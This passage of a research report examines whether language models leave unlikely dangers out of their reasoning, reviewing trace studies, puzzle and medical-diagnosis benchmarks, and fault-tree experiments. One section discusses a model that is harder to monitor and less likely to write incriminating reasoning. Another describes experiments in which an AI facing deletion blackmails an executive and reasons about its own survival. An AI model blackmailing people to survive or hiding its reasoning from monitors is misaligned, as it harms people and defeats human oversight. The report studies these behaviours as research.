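Another difficulty is that a model may settle on its answer early in the trace. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's answer before any reasoning, then interrupted its trace after every sentence and made it answer at once. Averaged over their tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its provisional answer at some point in only 32% of questions. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

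Results varied widely around this average. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at least once on 81% of mathematics problems with numerical answers, but on only 2% of questions about which software tool to use. On harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the final change. If the engineer's question is like the tool questions, the assistant may have favoured going ahead before it wrote anything. In that case, a danger it mentions late may have little effect on the advice, and readers can learn little about what produced the advice from the fact that the explanation omits a danger.

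This result may not carry over to unlikely dangers, because Datta and colleagues recorded which answer was most likely but not by how much. A mention of the backup could cut the probability of "go ahead" from 95% to 60%, and the recorded answer would stay the same. For a question about risk, that drop might be the most important event in the trace. The models were also small, with at most 30 billion parameters.

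The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ sometimes drift from plain English into strings of unrelated words in their traces, then return to clear prose for the final answer. The drift is more common late in a trace and on harder questions. When QwQ had to answer using only the text before the drift began, it gave 36% more wrong answers, so the text after that point seems to help it answer correctly. Across repeated runs on the same questions, though, QwQ was no more accurate when its traces were harder to read. Someone checking a trace could easily miss a danger in such a passage. This matters for testing the opposite claim, because if it is right, extra dangers should appear late in long traces, where the drift is more common.

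### What OpenAI's Astra changes

A model can also do more of its reasoning outside the written text. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) explains that part of Astra uses a design called recurrent depth. A model with this design passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so some of its reasoning is never written out.

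Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes the report. OpenAI's researchers say they limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, says reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the written trace. It may let a model use fewer written steps, but so would making the model larger.

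OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are weak evidence about whether Astra writes down the ordinary risks of a database migration. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more relevant observation, quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), that Astra seems able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". A model that can do this could also consider the state of a backup without mentioning it. The studies of traces described above used much weaker models. If those models didn't mention a risk, that was probably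 better evidence that they had overlooked it than it would be now.

### Inserting the missing outcome

When a reasoning trace doesn't mention a danger, researchers can test whether the model overlooked it. They cut the trace before its conclusion, insert a sentence such as "The backup might be corrupt", let the model continue many times, and compare the answers with those from continuations without the sentence. The added sentence should change the answers little if the model had already taken the danger into account, but may change them a lot if it hadn't.

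Any alarming sentence might make a model more cautious, so a control helps. Suppose the assistant advises waiting in 20 of 100 continuations with no inserted sentence and in 75 of 100 with the sentence about the backup. If an equally alarming sentence about a harmless feature of the migration raises the count from 20 to 35, then alarm alone explains 15 of the 55 extra cases, and the other 40 have to do with the backup in particular.

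The main difficulty is that a model may not treat an inserted sentence as part of its own reasoning. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where an AI system managing a company's email can blackmail an executive or expose private information. They inserted sentences that expressed doubts, ethical concerns or alternatives. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or copied from other traces barely changed how often the model took these actions. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the same meaning at that point, the effects were much larger, and some sentences eliminated the behaviour completely.

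The text right after the insertion helps explain the gap. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby text in about 25% of cases, compared with 11% for sentences the model produced itself. The inserted text often didn't fit what came before, and the model ignored it or quickly wrote over it.

This is a problem for studying omissions. A researcher can resample a few hundred times to get a natural sentence about the bad backup if the assistant mentions it in one continuation out of 200, but has to write the sentence if the assistant never does. So the method is least reliable for the dangers that a model omits most consistently. A small shift after a handwritten insertion could mean that the model had already considered the danger without writing it down, that it gave the danger too little weight, or that it ignored the sentence. A large shift is more informative,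 but it doesn't show that the new advice is better.

The reverse experiment removes a consideration from traces that mention it. Models often write a deleted idea again a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed away, then measured how the final decision changed. In the blackmail scenario, the AI system learns that the company is about to wipe it, and its traces often contain statements about its own survival. These statements took only about one to four rounds of resampling to remove, and removing them hardly affected the rate of blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. Mentions of a danger could also have little effect on the final decision, so counting them may overstate how much a model's reasoning about risk affects its advice.

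### Looking inside the model

If a model considers a danger without writing it down, its activations should show some sign of it. Researchers can look for that sign with a probe, a simple formula trained to predict something from the activations. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict, after each sentence, whether the model's provisional answer matched its eventual one. By stopping the reasoning when the probe predicted a match with high confidence, they saved about 500 tokens per question and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. A single probe trained on all the tasks worked about as well as a separate probe for each task.

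Their probe detects whether an answer has settled, not which considerations led to it. For the engineer's question, a researcher could train a different probe on traces that discuss an unusable backup and traces that discuss a sound one, then apply it to traces that mention neither. Without both kinds of training trace, the probe might respond only to the topic of backups, which the assistant will represent whenever it reads a backup log, even if it never considers that the backup might fail.

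Even a reliable signal from the probe wouldn't show that the danger affected the advice. To test that, the researcher would have to change the activations, for example by removing the pattern that the probe detects, and see whether the assistant recommends going ahead more often. If the probe finds nothing, the model may have omitted the danger, or it may have represented the danger in a form that the probe wasn't trained to recognise. Tools that translate activations into sentences don't require the researcher to name a danger in advance, but nobody can verify their readings. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give outsiders for their strongest models.

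### Measuring whether a doubt changes the answer

An experiment on unanswerable questions provides a good template for measurement, although it does not concern rare disasters. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a fact needed for the solution from arithmetic and mathematics problems. They also generated formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" The right response is to point out that necessary information is missing.

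They split each trace into steps and had GPT-4o judge three times whether a step expressed doubt that the problem had a solution, taking the majority verdict. This gave the share of traces that contained such a doubt and the average step at which it first appeared. Separately, they measured how often the final answer identified the missing fact and either declined to give a solution or asked for more information. On 582 altered school-level problems, three of the models had these results:

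| Model | Traces containing the doubt | Average step of first doubt | Answers that acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 83.3% | 3.9 | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 16.0% |

The models nearly always noticed the problem early, but they usually answered anyway. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens for an altered problem, compared with 1,226 for the original, and spent much of the extra length rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. On the undefined formulas, all of its traces contained the doubt, but only 6% of its answers reflected it. The models discounted the problem rather than omitting it from their reasoning, a difference that final answers alone would not have shown.

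Longer reasoning didn't always go with worse answers. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, identified the missing fact in 56% of the school-level problems, compared with 47% for GPT-4o, which answers without a long trace. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and in newer ones, doubts raised in the reasoning may affect the answer more often.

The same measurements would work for a planted danger. Suppose a researcher gives the assistant the log with the 3-gigabyte backup 100 times. In 40 traces, the assistant mentions that the backup may be bad, and in nine of those it advises waiting. In the other 60, it never mentions this, and it advises waiting once. That leaves 59 failures that look like omissions and 31 in which the assistant discounted the danger. Asking the assistant to list more dangers might help with the 59, but it would do nothing for the 31. A forecast in which a model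 mentions a currency reform and then drops it would fall in the second group.

The researcher could also force the model to answer just before and just after each first mention, and record the probability of every option, not only the most likely one. That would show whether the mention itself changed the advice. But like the missing-premise test, this works only because the experimenter planted the problem and knows the right response to it. Nobody has a complete list of what a trace should contain for an ordinary question about risk, so researchers who want to measure omission directly have turned to questions where every valid answer is known.

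## Experiments that count the possibilities a model lists

A researcher can easily count the possibilities a model omits when there is a complete list of right answers to compare against. For logic puzzles, a program can work out all the valid answers. In medicine, doctors can agree on the conditions that a set of symptoms should bring to mind, including some that are unlikely but deadly.

### Listing every valid answer to a puzzle

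*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of three kinds of puzzle in which many hypotheses fit the same data. In the first, the model sees what happens when someone disturbs one part of a network, and proposes diagrams of which parts influence which. In the second, it sees a stack of blocks from above and proposes three-dimensional structures. In the third, it proposes logical rules that could explain how two parents' traits determine a child's. The puzzles are small enough for a program to check every possible hypothesis and keep all those that fit the data.

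The blocks make the easiest example. Suppose the view from above shows two filled squares, and stacks can be up to three blocks high. Blocks can't float, so each filled square holds a stack of one, two or three blocks. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 valid structures. The researchers usually request as many proposals as there are valid answers, so the model makes nine. They then calculate three measures:

validity = (valid proposals) / (all proposals)

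uniqueness = (proposals that don't repeat an earlier one) / (all proposals)

recovery = (different valid proposals) / (all valid answers)

If one of the nine proposals has a floating block and two of the other eight repeat earlier structures, validity is 8/9 (89%) and uniqueness is 7/9 (78%). Recovery measures coverage, the share of all valid possibilities that a model lists. In this example, the model has found six of the nine possible valid structures, so recovery is 67%.

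Chen and colleagues score only the final proposals, so they count a hypothesis as missing whether the model never raised it or raised it in its reasoning trace and then dropped it.

### Recovery by model and difficulty

The table shows average recovery for the hardest version of the first two puzzles and for all three versions of the logical rules. Chen and colleagues classify the first five models as reasoning models.

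| Model | Networks, hardest | Blocks, hardest | Rules, easy | Rules, medium | Rules, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 72% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 95% | 100% | 72% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 85% | 83% | 54% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 49% | 70% | 48% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 14% | 38% | 27% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 6% | 29% | 15% | 11% |

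Three of the models had almost perfect scores on the network and block puzzles, so the researchers gave them larger ones, with 160 valid networks and 125 valid block structures. Every proposal was still valid, but many were repeats, and the share of valid answers the models found fell to between 58% and 72% for the networks and between 65% and 79% for the blocks. Checking only whether each answer was correct would not have revealed this problem.

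By the missed-sample formula, a sampler that drew 160 times at random, with replacement, from 160 equally likely answers would find about 63% of them. On the larger puzzles, the models did roughly as well overall as this unbiased random search. That is poor recovery for models whose prompts included their earlier proposals, because they could have avoided every repeat.

A sampler with strong preferences would do much worse. Chen and colleagues show that if K favourite answers hold a share α of the sampler's probability, then N draws without memory find on average at most

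K + N × (1 − α)

different answers. If ten favourites hold 99% of the probability, 160 draws find at most 10 + 160 × 0.01 = 11.6 answers on average, or about 7% of the 160.

On the hard logical rules, the stronger models missed possibilities for a different reason. Only 52% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proposals were valid, which by itself kept its recovery, 47%, from being much higher. More of GPT-4o's proposals were valid (68%), but it repeated itself so much that it recovered only 14%. Low recovery can therefore mean that a model repeats the same ideas, or that it proposes more varied ones but gets many of them wrong.

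The five reasoning models recovered more than the other two in every column, which counts against the idea that reasoning itself makes a model lose possibilities. But this isn't a controlled comparison, because most of the reasoning models were also newer. Claude Opus 4 recovered the least of the five and also used the fewest tokens, averaging about 390,000 per run, close to GPT-4o's 320,000. The other four averaged between 1.3 and 2.5 million. That fits the idea that longer reasoning brings up more possibilities, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the most and came only fourth on the hardest versions of all three puzzles.

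### Which answers the models left out

The models missed complex rules more often than simple ones. Chen and colleagues divided the hard logical rules into simple ones, with up to three operators such as "and" or "not", and complex ones, with four or five. The seven models each recovered between 17% and 68% of the simple rules and 0% of the complex ones.

Tripling the number of proposals didn't solve this, as recovery changed by −1.4, +1.8 and −9.9 percentage points for three models. By comparison, if an answer had a 50% chance of appearing in the original run, tripling the number of independent draws would raise that chance to 88%. Changing the temperature or top-p also made little difference.

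Next, the researchers asked for rules of each complexity in turn. Grok 4 found 17% of the complex rules, up from 0%, three other models found 3%, and the remaining three still found none. GPT-5 was among those that found 3%, but it missed so many more simple rules than before that its total recovery fell from 39% to 31%. Most models couldn't produce the missing rules even when asked for that type, so a lack of ability explains the result at least as well as the neglect that the strong claim describes.

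The complex rules also matter less than one would expect from their number. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 patterns of output, and many of the longer expressions are equivalent to a short one. For example, "x and (x or y)" always gives the same result as "x". Chen and colleagues merge only the simplest rewritings, such as swapping the order of two terms, and count the rest as different mechanisms.

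In a study of reasoning traces, researchers gave three models a puzzle with a single observation and 40 valid expressions, and asked for an explanation of each hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 of the 40, Grok 4 found 22 and GPT-4o found nine. All three started with simple expressions, moved on to more complex ones and stopped early. A keyword search of the traces suggested that Gemini and Grok stopped because they treated their lists as sufficient, whereas GPT-4o's traces described its list as complete.

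A single observation leaves at most eight of the 16 output patterns possible, so a model could cover every possible result of the next observation with eight expressions and still score only 20%. This is like marking down the engineer planning a database migration for listing "the backup is corrupt" once without adding four longer descriptions of the same fault. GPT-4o's claim that its list was complete was still wrong by the test's standard, and an engineer who read such a claim in a trace would have no way of knowing that.

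Chen and colleagues also tested the models on real data about six yeast genes, which showed which combinations of disabled genes killed the cell. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every hypothesis consistent with the data, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 86%, and the other three models produced no valid hypotheses. The set of consistent hypotheses was very small, since the scores are all multiples of one-seventh.

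The puzzles give exact counts, but their hypotheses have no probabilities or consequences, so overlooking a complex rule is different from overlooking an unlikely disaster. Medical diagnosis is closer to the original question because the possible conditions vary in how common and how dangerous they are.

### The 80% failure rate in medical diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A careful doctor includes some unlikely ones, because a cheap test can rule out a disease that would kill the patient if missed.

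*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went from the differential diagnosis to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study, announced that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. Failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

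Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every right option and excluded every wrong one, so their results don't show that models leave out four of every five conditions they should consider. A commentary on the website Peter Attia MD contrasts this strict measure with ordinary accuracy, which gives partial credit.

Models score much higher on differential questions when they receive partial credit. In the study's regression, accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses, so if models scored 90% to 95% on final diagnoses, they scored roughly 70% to 75% on differentials. The same answers can produce a high failure rate, because one wrong option fails the whole question. For example, if a model judges each of six options correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all six right only 0.75⁶, or 18%,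 of the time, and its failure rate will be 82%.

The strict score also penalises a model for cautiously listing extra options. If a question has four right options, a model fails if it lists only three of them, but also if it lists all four and adds an unlikely but frightening fifth. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but a failure rate that combines missing and extra items can't establish this.

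It's also doubtful that the models had to generate the conditions themselves. In the MSD Manual's questions, readers select all the options that apply, and the researchers presented the questions exactly as the manual does. The models replied in free text, which medical students then matched to the preset options. This description suggests that the prompts included the options. If so, the test measured whether models recognise a relevant condition, which is easier than generating it unprompted, and a condition missing from a model's answer would be a discounted outcome rather than an omitted one.

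The article's main text breaks the failures down by type of question and by the patient's age and sex, but not by how common or dangerous the condition was, so it doesn't show whether the missed conditions were the rare ones. The researchers didn't compare the models with doctors.

The study also provides little evidence about long reasoning traces, because the researchers left reasoning switched off in models where it was optional. Models that their developers had optimised for reasoning still did better, averaging 0.76 on a score that combines the five types of question, compared with 0.67 for the others. The newest models tested date from 2025.

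### Diagnoses that models had to think of

A better test of omission gives the model a case without any answer options. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* tested ChatGPT-3.5 this way on 40 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which are often hard. The model first listed possible diagnoses, then narrowed the list to the most likely one. In 23 cases, the list did not include the right diagnosis. In six more, the model listed the right diagnosis but chose another, and in the other 11 it chose correctly. Most of the errors were therefore missing diagnoses, which choosing better from the list could not have fixed.

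A later model did much better on cases from the same journal. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, on 143 of them. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Of the 31 lists without the exact diagnosis, two doctors found something very close or at least potentially helpful in 28 and nothing useful in the other three.

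Some of the cases could have been in the model's training data. The model scored 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also used 76 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. At triage, when staff know least about the patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, while two experienced doctors did so in 55% and 50%. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* found that all five models it tested gave more comprehensive lists of possible diagnoses than the doctors in another emergency department did. Doctors working under pressure therefore seem to leave out more possibilities than language models do.

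These results are about whether the model listed the condition that the patient turned out to have. A list that includes it can score well and still omit several dangerous alternatives, because the scoring doesn't penalize leaving out diseases that the patient didn't have. Similarly, if the assistant in the migration example were judged only on migrations that went well, it could omit the corrupt backup every time and still get full marks.

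### Conditions a doctor can't afford to miss

One part of the o1 study avoids this problem by scoring the dangerous conditions directly. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. The researchers used teaching cases for which an earlier study had drawn up lists of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, checked by three internal medicine specialists. For someone with chest pain, such a list might include a heart attack and a tear in the main artery. The model saw only the information available at triage and listed possible diagnoses. The researchers counted how many of the cannot-miss diagnoses it included.

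In the median case, o1-preview included 92% of them. In a quarter of cases it included 62% or fewer. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. Brodeur and colleagues name the lack of clear improvement as a limitation. With only 18 cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

Doctors also graded how well each answer to the same cases set out its clinical reasoning, on a ten-point scale. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 47 for GPT-4 and 28 for senior doctors. An answer can therefore look much better reasoned without clearly covering more of the dangers, and a reader who trusts a polished explanation may overestimate how thorough the search for them was.

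*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed nearly 1,500 outputs from a system used in African primary care. Reviewers judged the list of possible diagnoses partial or incomplete in 15% of the outputs, and found major gaps or misleading information in 1.6%. In one of these, a 28-year-old woman had pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and the system didn't suggest a pregnancy test. Such pain can come from a pregnancy growing outside the womb, which can be fatal. A language model would very probably recognise this danger if asked about it, so the system seems to have overlooked the possibility rather than lacked the knowledge. A single output can't show whether it would do so again.

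### Whether models miss rare diseases more often

To find out whether models mainly omit rare conditions, researchers have to compare them with common ones. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *MeDxAgent* using 4,421 cases. They classed a disease as common if it affects more than one person in 100 and as rare if it affects fewer than one in 2,000. GPT-4o played a doctor who could ask a simulated patient up to 20 questions. It correctly diagnosed 56.3% of common cases, 55.4% of those in between and 37.1% of rare ones.

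The researchers then built a larger system around the same model. It summarised the conversation, consulted nine simulated specialists and a simulated general physician, and looked up the patient's symptoms in a medical database. Accuracy on rare diseases rose to 49.0%, a larger gain than in the other two groups. This suggests a wider search can find some of the diagnoses the model missed, although the database also supplied information the model may have lacked.

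Sound reasoning can produce a gap like this. If a set of symptoms comes from a common disease in 95 of 100 patients and a rare one in the other five, a doctor who can give only one answer should always name the common disease, even though this gets every common case right and every rare case wrong. Sanghvi and colleagues scored a single final diagnosis, so their result doesn't distinguish rare diseases that the model never considered from those it considered and reasonably ranked second. Their test also contains far more rare diseases than a clinic would see, so a model that uses base rates sensibly scores lower on it than it would in a clinic.

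The choice of cases can reverse the result. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked ten models for five ranked diagnoses in each of 720 radiology cases. In published teaching cases, nine of the ten scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones. In routine hospital cases where the models had only the patient's history, seven of the ten scored higher on common diseases. Teachers tend to choose rare cases with memorable features, and the models may have seen some of the published ones in training. Scores also depended on rank, with a correct diagnosis in fifth place earning a fifth of the marks it would have earned in first, so a model could list the rare disease every time and still score badly on it.

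Studies that test only rare diseases give widely different figures:

- *MIMIC-RD* (2026), which drew its cases from real clinical notes, reports that models do far worse at listing rare diseases than earlier work had suggested.
- *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly diagnosed 36 of 40 rare bone and joint diseases. In at least one of Claude's four errors, the right disease was on its list but not in first place.

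A study of rare blood diseases helps explain why results vary so much. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the unpublished hospital records of 158 patients with nine such diseases and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. The best model, o1-preview, included the right one in 70.3% of cases. All seven models did badly on the same four diseases, whose patients' records contained fewer telling keywords. Of the five diseases the models detected more often, four also had many more publications about them. The fifth, acquired haemophilia, had few publications, but the models detected it especially well. All nine diseases are rare, so rarity alone can't explain the pattern, and clear clues in the record may matter more.

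The lists also varied between runs. For GPT-4o, the overlap between repeated lists was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two lists of ten would share fewer than three diagnoses. Most of the more accurate models gave more variable lists. The weak claim predicts this variation, which suggests that combining several lists would find more of the rare diseases. Yu and colleagues don't report how many diagnoses were missing from all five runs, which would test the strong claim.

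One experiment measured how a model's omissions affect doctors who read its list. Twenty-eight doctors each diagnosed five patients, first alone, then with ten diagnoses suggested by o1, and finally with o1's reasoning as well. The suggestions helped the less experienced doctors most. But when the right disease was missing from the list, doctors seldom improved on their first answer and sometimes did worse. Reading the model's reasoning did not help them notice that the disease was missing.

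The total number of correct conditions a model lists doesn't show whether it overlooks unlikely ones. If each case has four common and four rare conditions that a good list should contain, a model that includes 75% of them overall might include 75% of each kind, or all of the common ones and half of the rare ones. Only separate counts can distinguish these, and the count of rare conditions also needs a baseline, since a short list should leave out some conditions with a 1% chance. Severity should be tested separately from rarity, because many rare diseases are mild and some common conditions, such as heart attacks, are deadly. The most informative test would compare dangerous and harmless conditions that are equally likely given the same symptoms. If models left out the dangerous ones more often, neither the length of the list nor the rarity of the disease could explain the difference.

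## Experiments that name the missing outcome

Researchers can study omission without a complete list of right answers if they know of one outcome that might be missing. They ask for the same judgment twice and name the outcome only once. Suppose a model puts the risk of serious trouble in the engineer's migration at 2% when the question doesn't mention the backup, and at 6% when the question adds "including a corrupt backup". The facts haven't changed, so the model probably overlooked the backup or gave it too little weight the first time. Researchers can also do this partway through the reasoning, by inserting a sentence that names the outcome into the reasoning trace.

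Psychologists have run such experiments on people since the 1970s, and theirs are still the clearest.

### The car that fails to start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use these trees to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people's estimates depend on the way a tree presents the problem, using the example of a car that fails to start.

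Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe the procedure. One group of college students saw a tree with six named causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the named causes. The instructions told everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility. Each person then estimated how many of every 100 delays came from each branch. These were the average answers:

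| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
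| *Correct figure for "all other problems"* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

The first pruned tree left out starting-system faults, ignition-system faults and mischief, so these all belonged under "all other problems". Because the first group had given these causes a total of 39%, "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose to only 14%, even though the instructions had drawn attention to it. That is close to the 12.8% expected if people had forgotten the removed causes completely and scaled up the rest to fill the gap.

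In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely than people who saw the full tree. This result is more worrying for the engineer, who needs to know the overall risk of going ahead as well as how it divides among the causes.

The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen mechanics who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6%. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5%, when the right figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But on average, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability into the catch-all, compared with about 16% for the students. The groups of mechanics were very small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*,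 also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

### Three explanations for the shortfall

A low figure for "all other problems" doesn't show what went on in anyone's mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations:

- Availability: people judge causes by how easily they come to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page may not come to mind at all.
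- Ambiguity: people think of the cause but file it under the wrong heading. Someone who sees no ignition branch might count a bad spark plug as an engine fault.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, so whatever remains must be rare.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied the story about where the tree came from, asked people to produce causes of their own, and watched how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad source of error, and ambiguity added to it when the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although participants had firm ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

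In this report's terms, availability produces omitted outcomes, while credibility would produce discounted ones. Omission therefore explains much of the human result. This may not be true of a language model, which might well treat a tidy list from a user as authoritative. Testing that would require varying the story again.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed the best-known general account of these effects, support theory, in 1994. Its central idea is that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

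P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description means replacing a broad category with a list of the cases it contains. If A covers exactly the cases A₁ and A₂, which can't both be true, the theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the cases therefore leaves support unchanged or increases it, and judging them one at a time can increase it further.

Let B be the battery, fuel and engine faults, with their support set at 100, and let A be everything else that can stop a car from starting. Students who saw A unpacked into four branches gave it a probability of 46.8%, which implies a support of 88, since 88/188 is about 47%. Students who saw A packed into "all other problems" gave it 14%, which implies a support of 16, since 16/116 is about 14%. Naming three causes made the same set of possibilities seem more than five times as well supported.

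Support theory also predicts that the probabilities of two complementary outcomes, such as "the car starts" and "the car doesn't start", will add up to 100%, because P(A, B) and P(B, A) have the same denominator in its formula.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains both patterns without any special role for descriptions. It supposes that people estimate probabilities by recalling past cases and that random errors creep into the recall. If someone misreads each case with probability d, an event with a true probability of p gets an average estimate of

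(1 − 2d) × p + d

If d is 5%, a recoverable failure with a true probability of 10% gets an estimate of 14%, and a lost backup with a true probability of 1% gets 5.9%. These estimates add up to 19.9%, but the combined event, "the migration fails", has a true probability of 11% and gets an estimate of 14.9%. The sum of the separate estimates exceeds the combined estimate by d, and each further part adds another d. The estimates for an event and its complement still add up to 100%, because their errors cancel.

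Under support theory, naming a danger can restore something left out of the earlier judgment. But if the noise account is right, each separately judged danger adds a few points however unlikely it is, so a researcher could raise the total by listing absurd dangers. At this error rate, ten impossible dangers would add 50 points.

### What exists for language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the pruned fault tree experiment, or of an unpacking experiment in Tversky and Koehler's form, with language models as the subjects. A researcher could do this cheaply by giving a model the full and pruned trees a few hundred times each, comparing the figures for "all other problems", and searching the reasoning traces for the removed causes. The traces would show directly whether the model had mentioned the ignition system when it gave a low figure, which is evidence that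 Fischhoff and colleagues lacked.

One anecdote shows that a model can leave a branch out of a fault tree unprompted. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes engineers asking Microsoft's Copilot for the fault tree of a system that needs any two of its three components to work. The system fails if A and B fail, if A and C fail, or if B and C fail. Copilot included only the first two combinations, and the engineers then told it that one was missing. If each component fails independently 1% of the time, the system fails about once in 3,400 uses, but Copilot's tree gives about once in 5,000. The tree looks reasonable at a glance but omits a third of the risk. However, this was a single exchange with an old system, and the missing combination was no rarer than the other two.

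Experiments on whether models' probabilities fit together come closer to support theory. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The models gave only a number, with no reasoning. The chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain should equal the chance of "rain or cold". The models' answers broke this rule and several like it in the same pattern as people's answers do, with the parts adding up to more than the whole. The larger models' answers deviated less from these rules.

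Zhu and Griffiths prefer an explanation in which the model combines a few imagined samples with a prior, meaning a starting assumption. If x of N samples contain the event, the estimate is

(x + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. This has an odd consequence for omitted outcomes. Suppose a model imagines ten migrations, none of which includes a lost backup, and that β is 1. While nobody names the lost backup, it contributes nothing to the model's advice. Once somebody asks for its probability, the model answers 1/12, or about 8%. The true figure is 1%, so the question has turned an underestimate into a large overestimate, and the model has learned nothing new about backups in between.

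These results are now mostly of historical interest. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 political questions that people had already answered. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%. It sometimes rated "A and B" as more likely than one of the two events, which is impossible, but never as more likely than each of them, an error people do make.

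Models also seem to use the vocabulary of probability more consistently than people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), 19 models converted probability words into percentages. Consistent answers for "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100. The models' averages added up to about 96, compared with 85 for people. Petridis and colleagues link this shortfall to the human findings on unpacking, but unpacking raises totals, and these are too low. The test concerns the meaning of words and involves no events that a model could overlook.

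### OptimismBench and the effect of being asked

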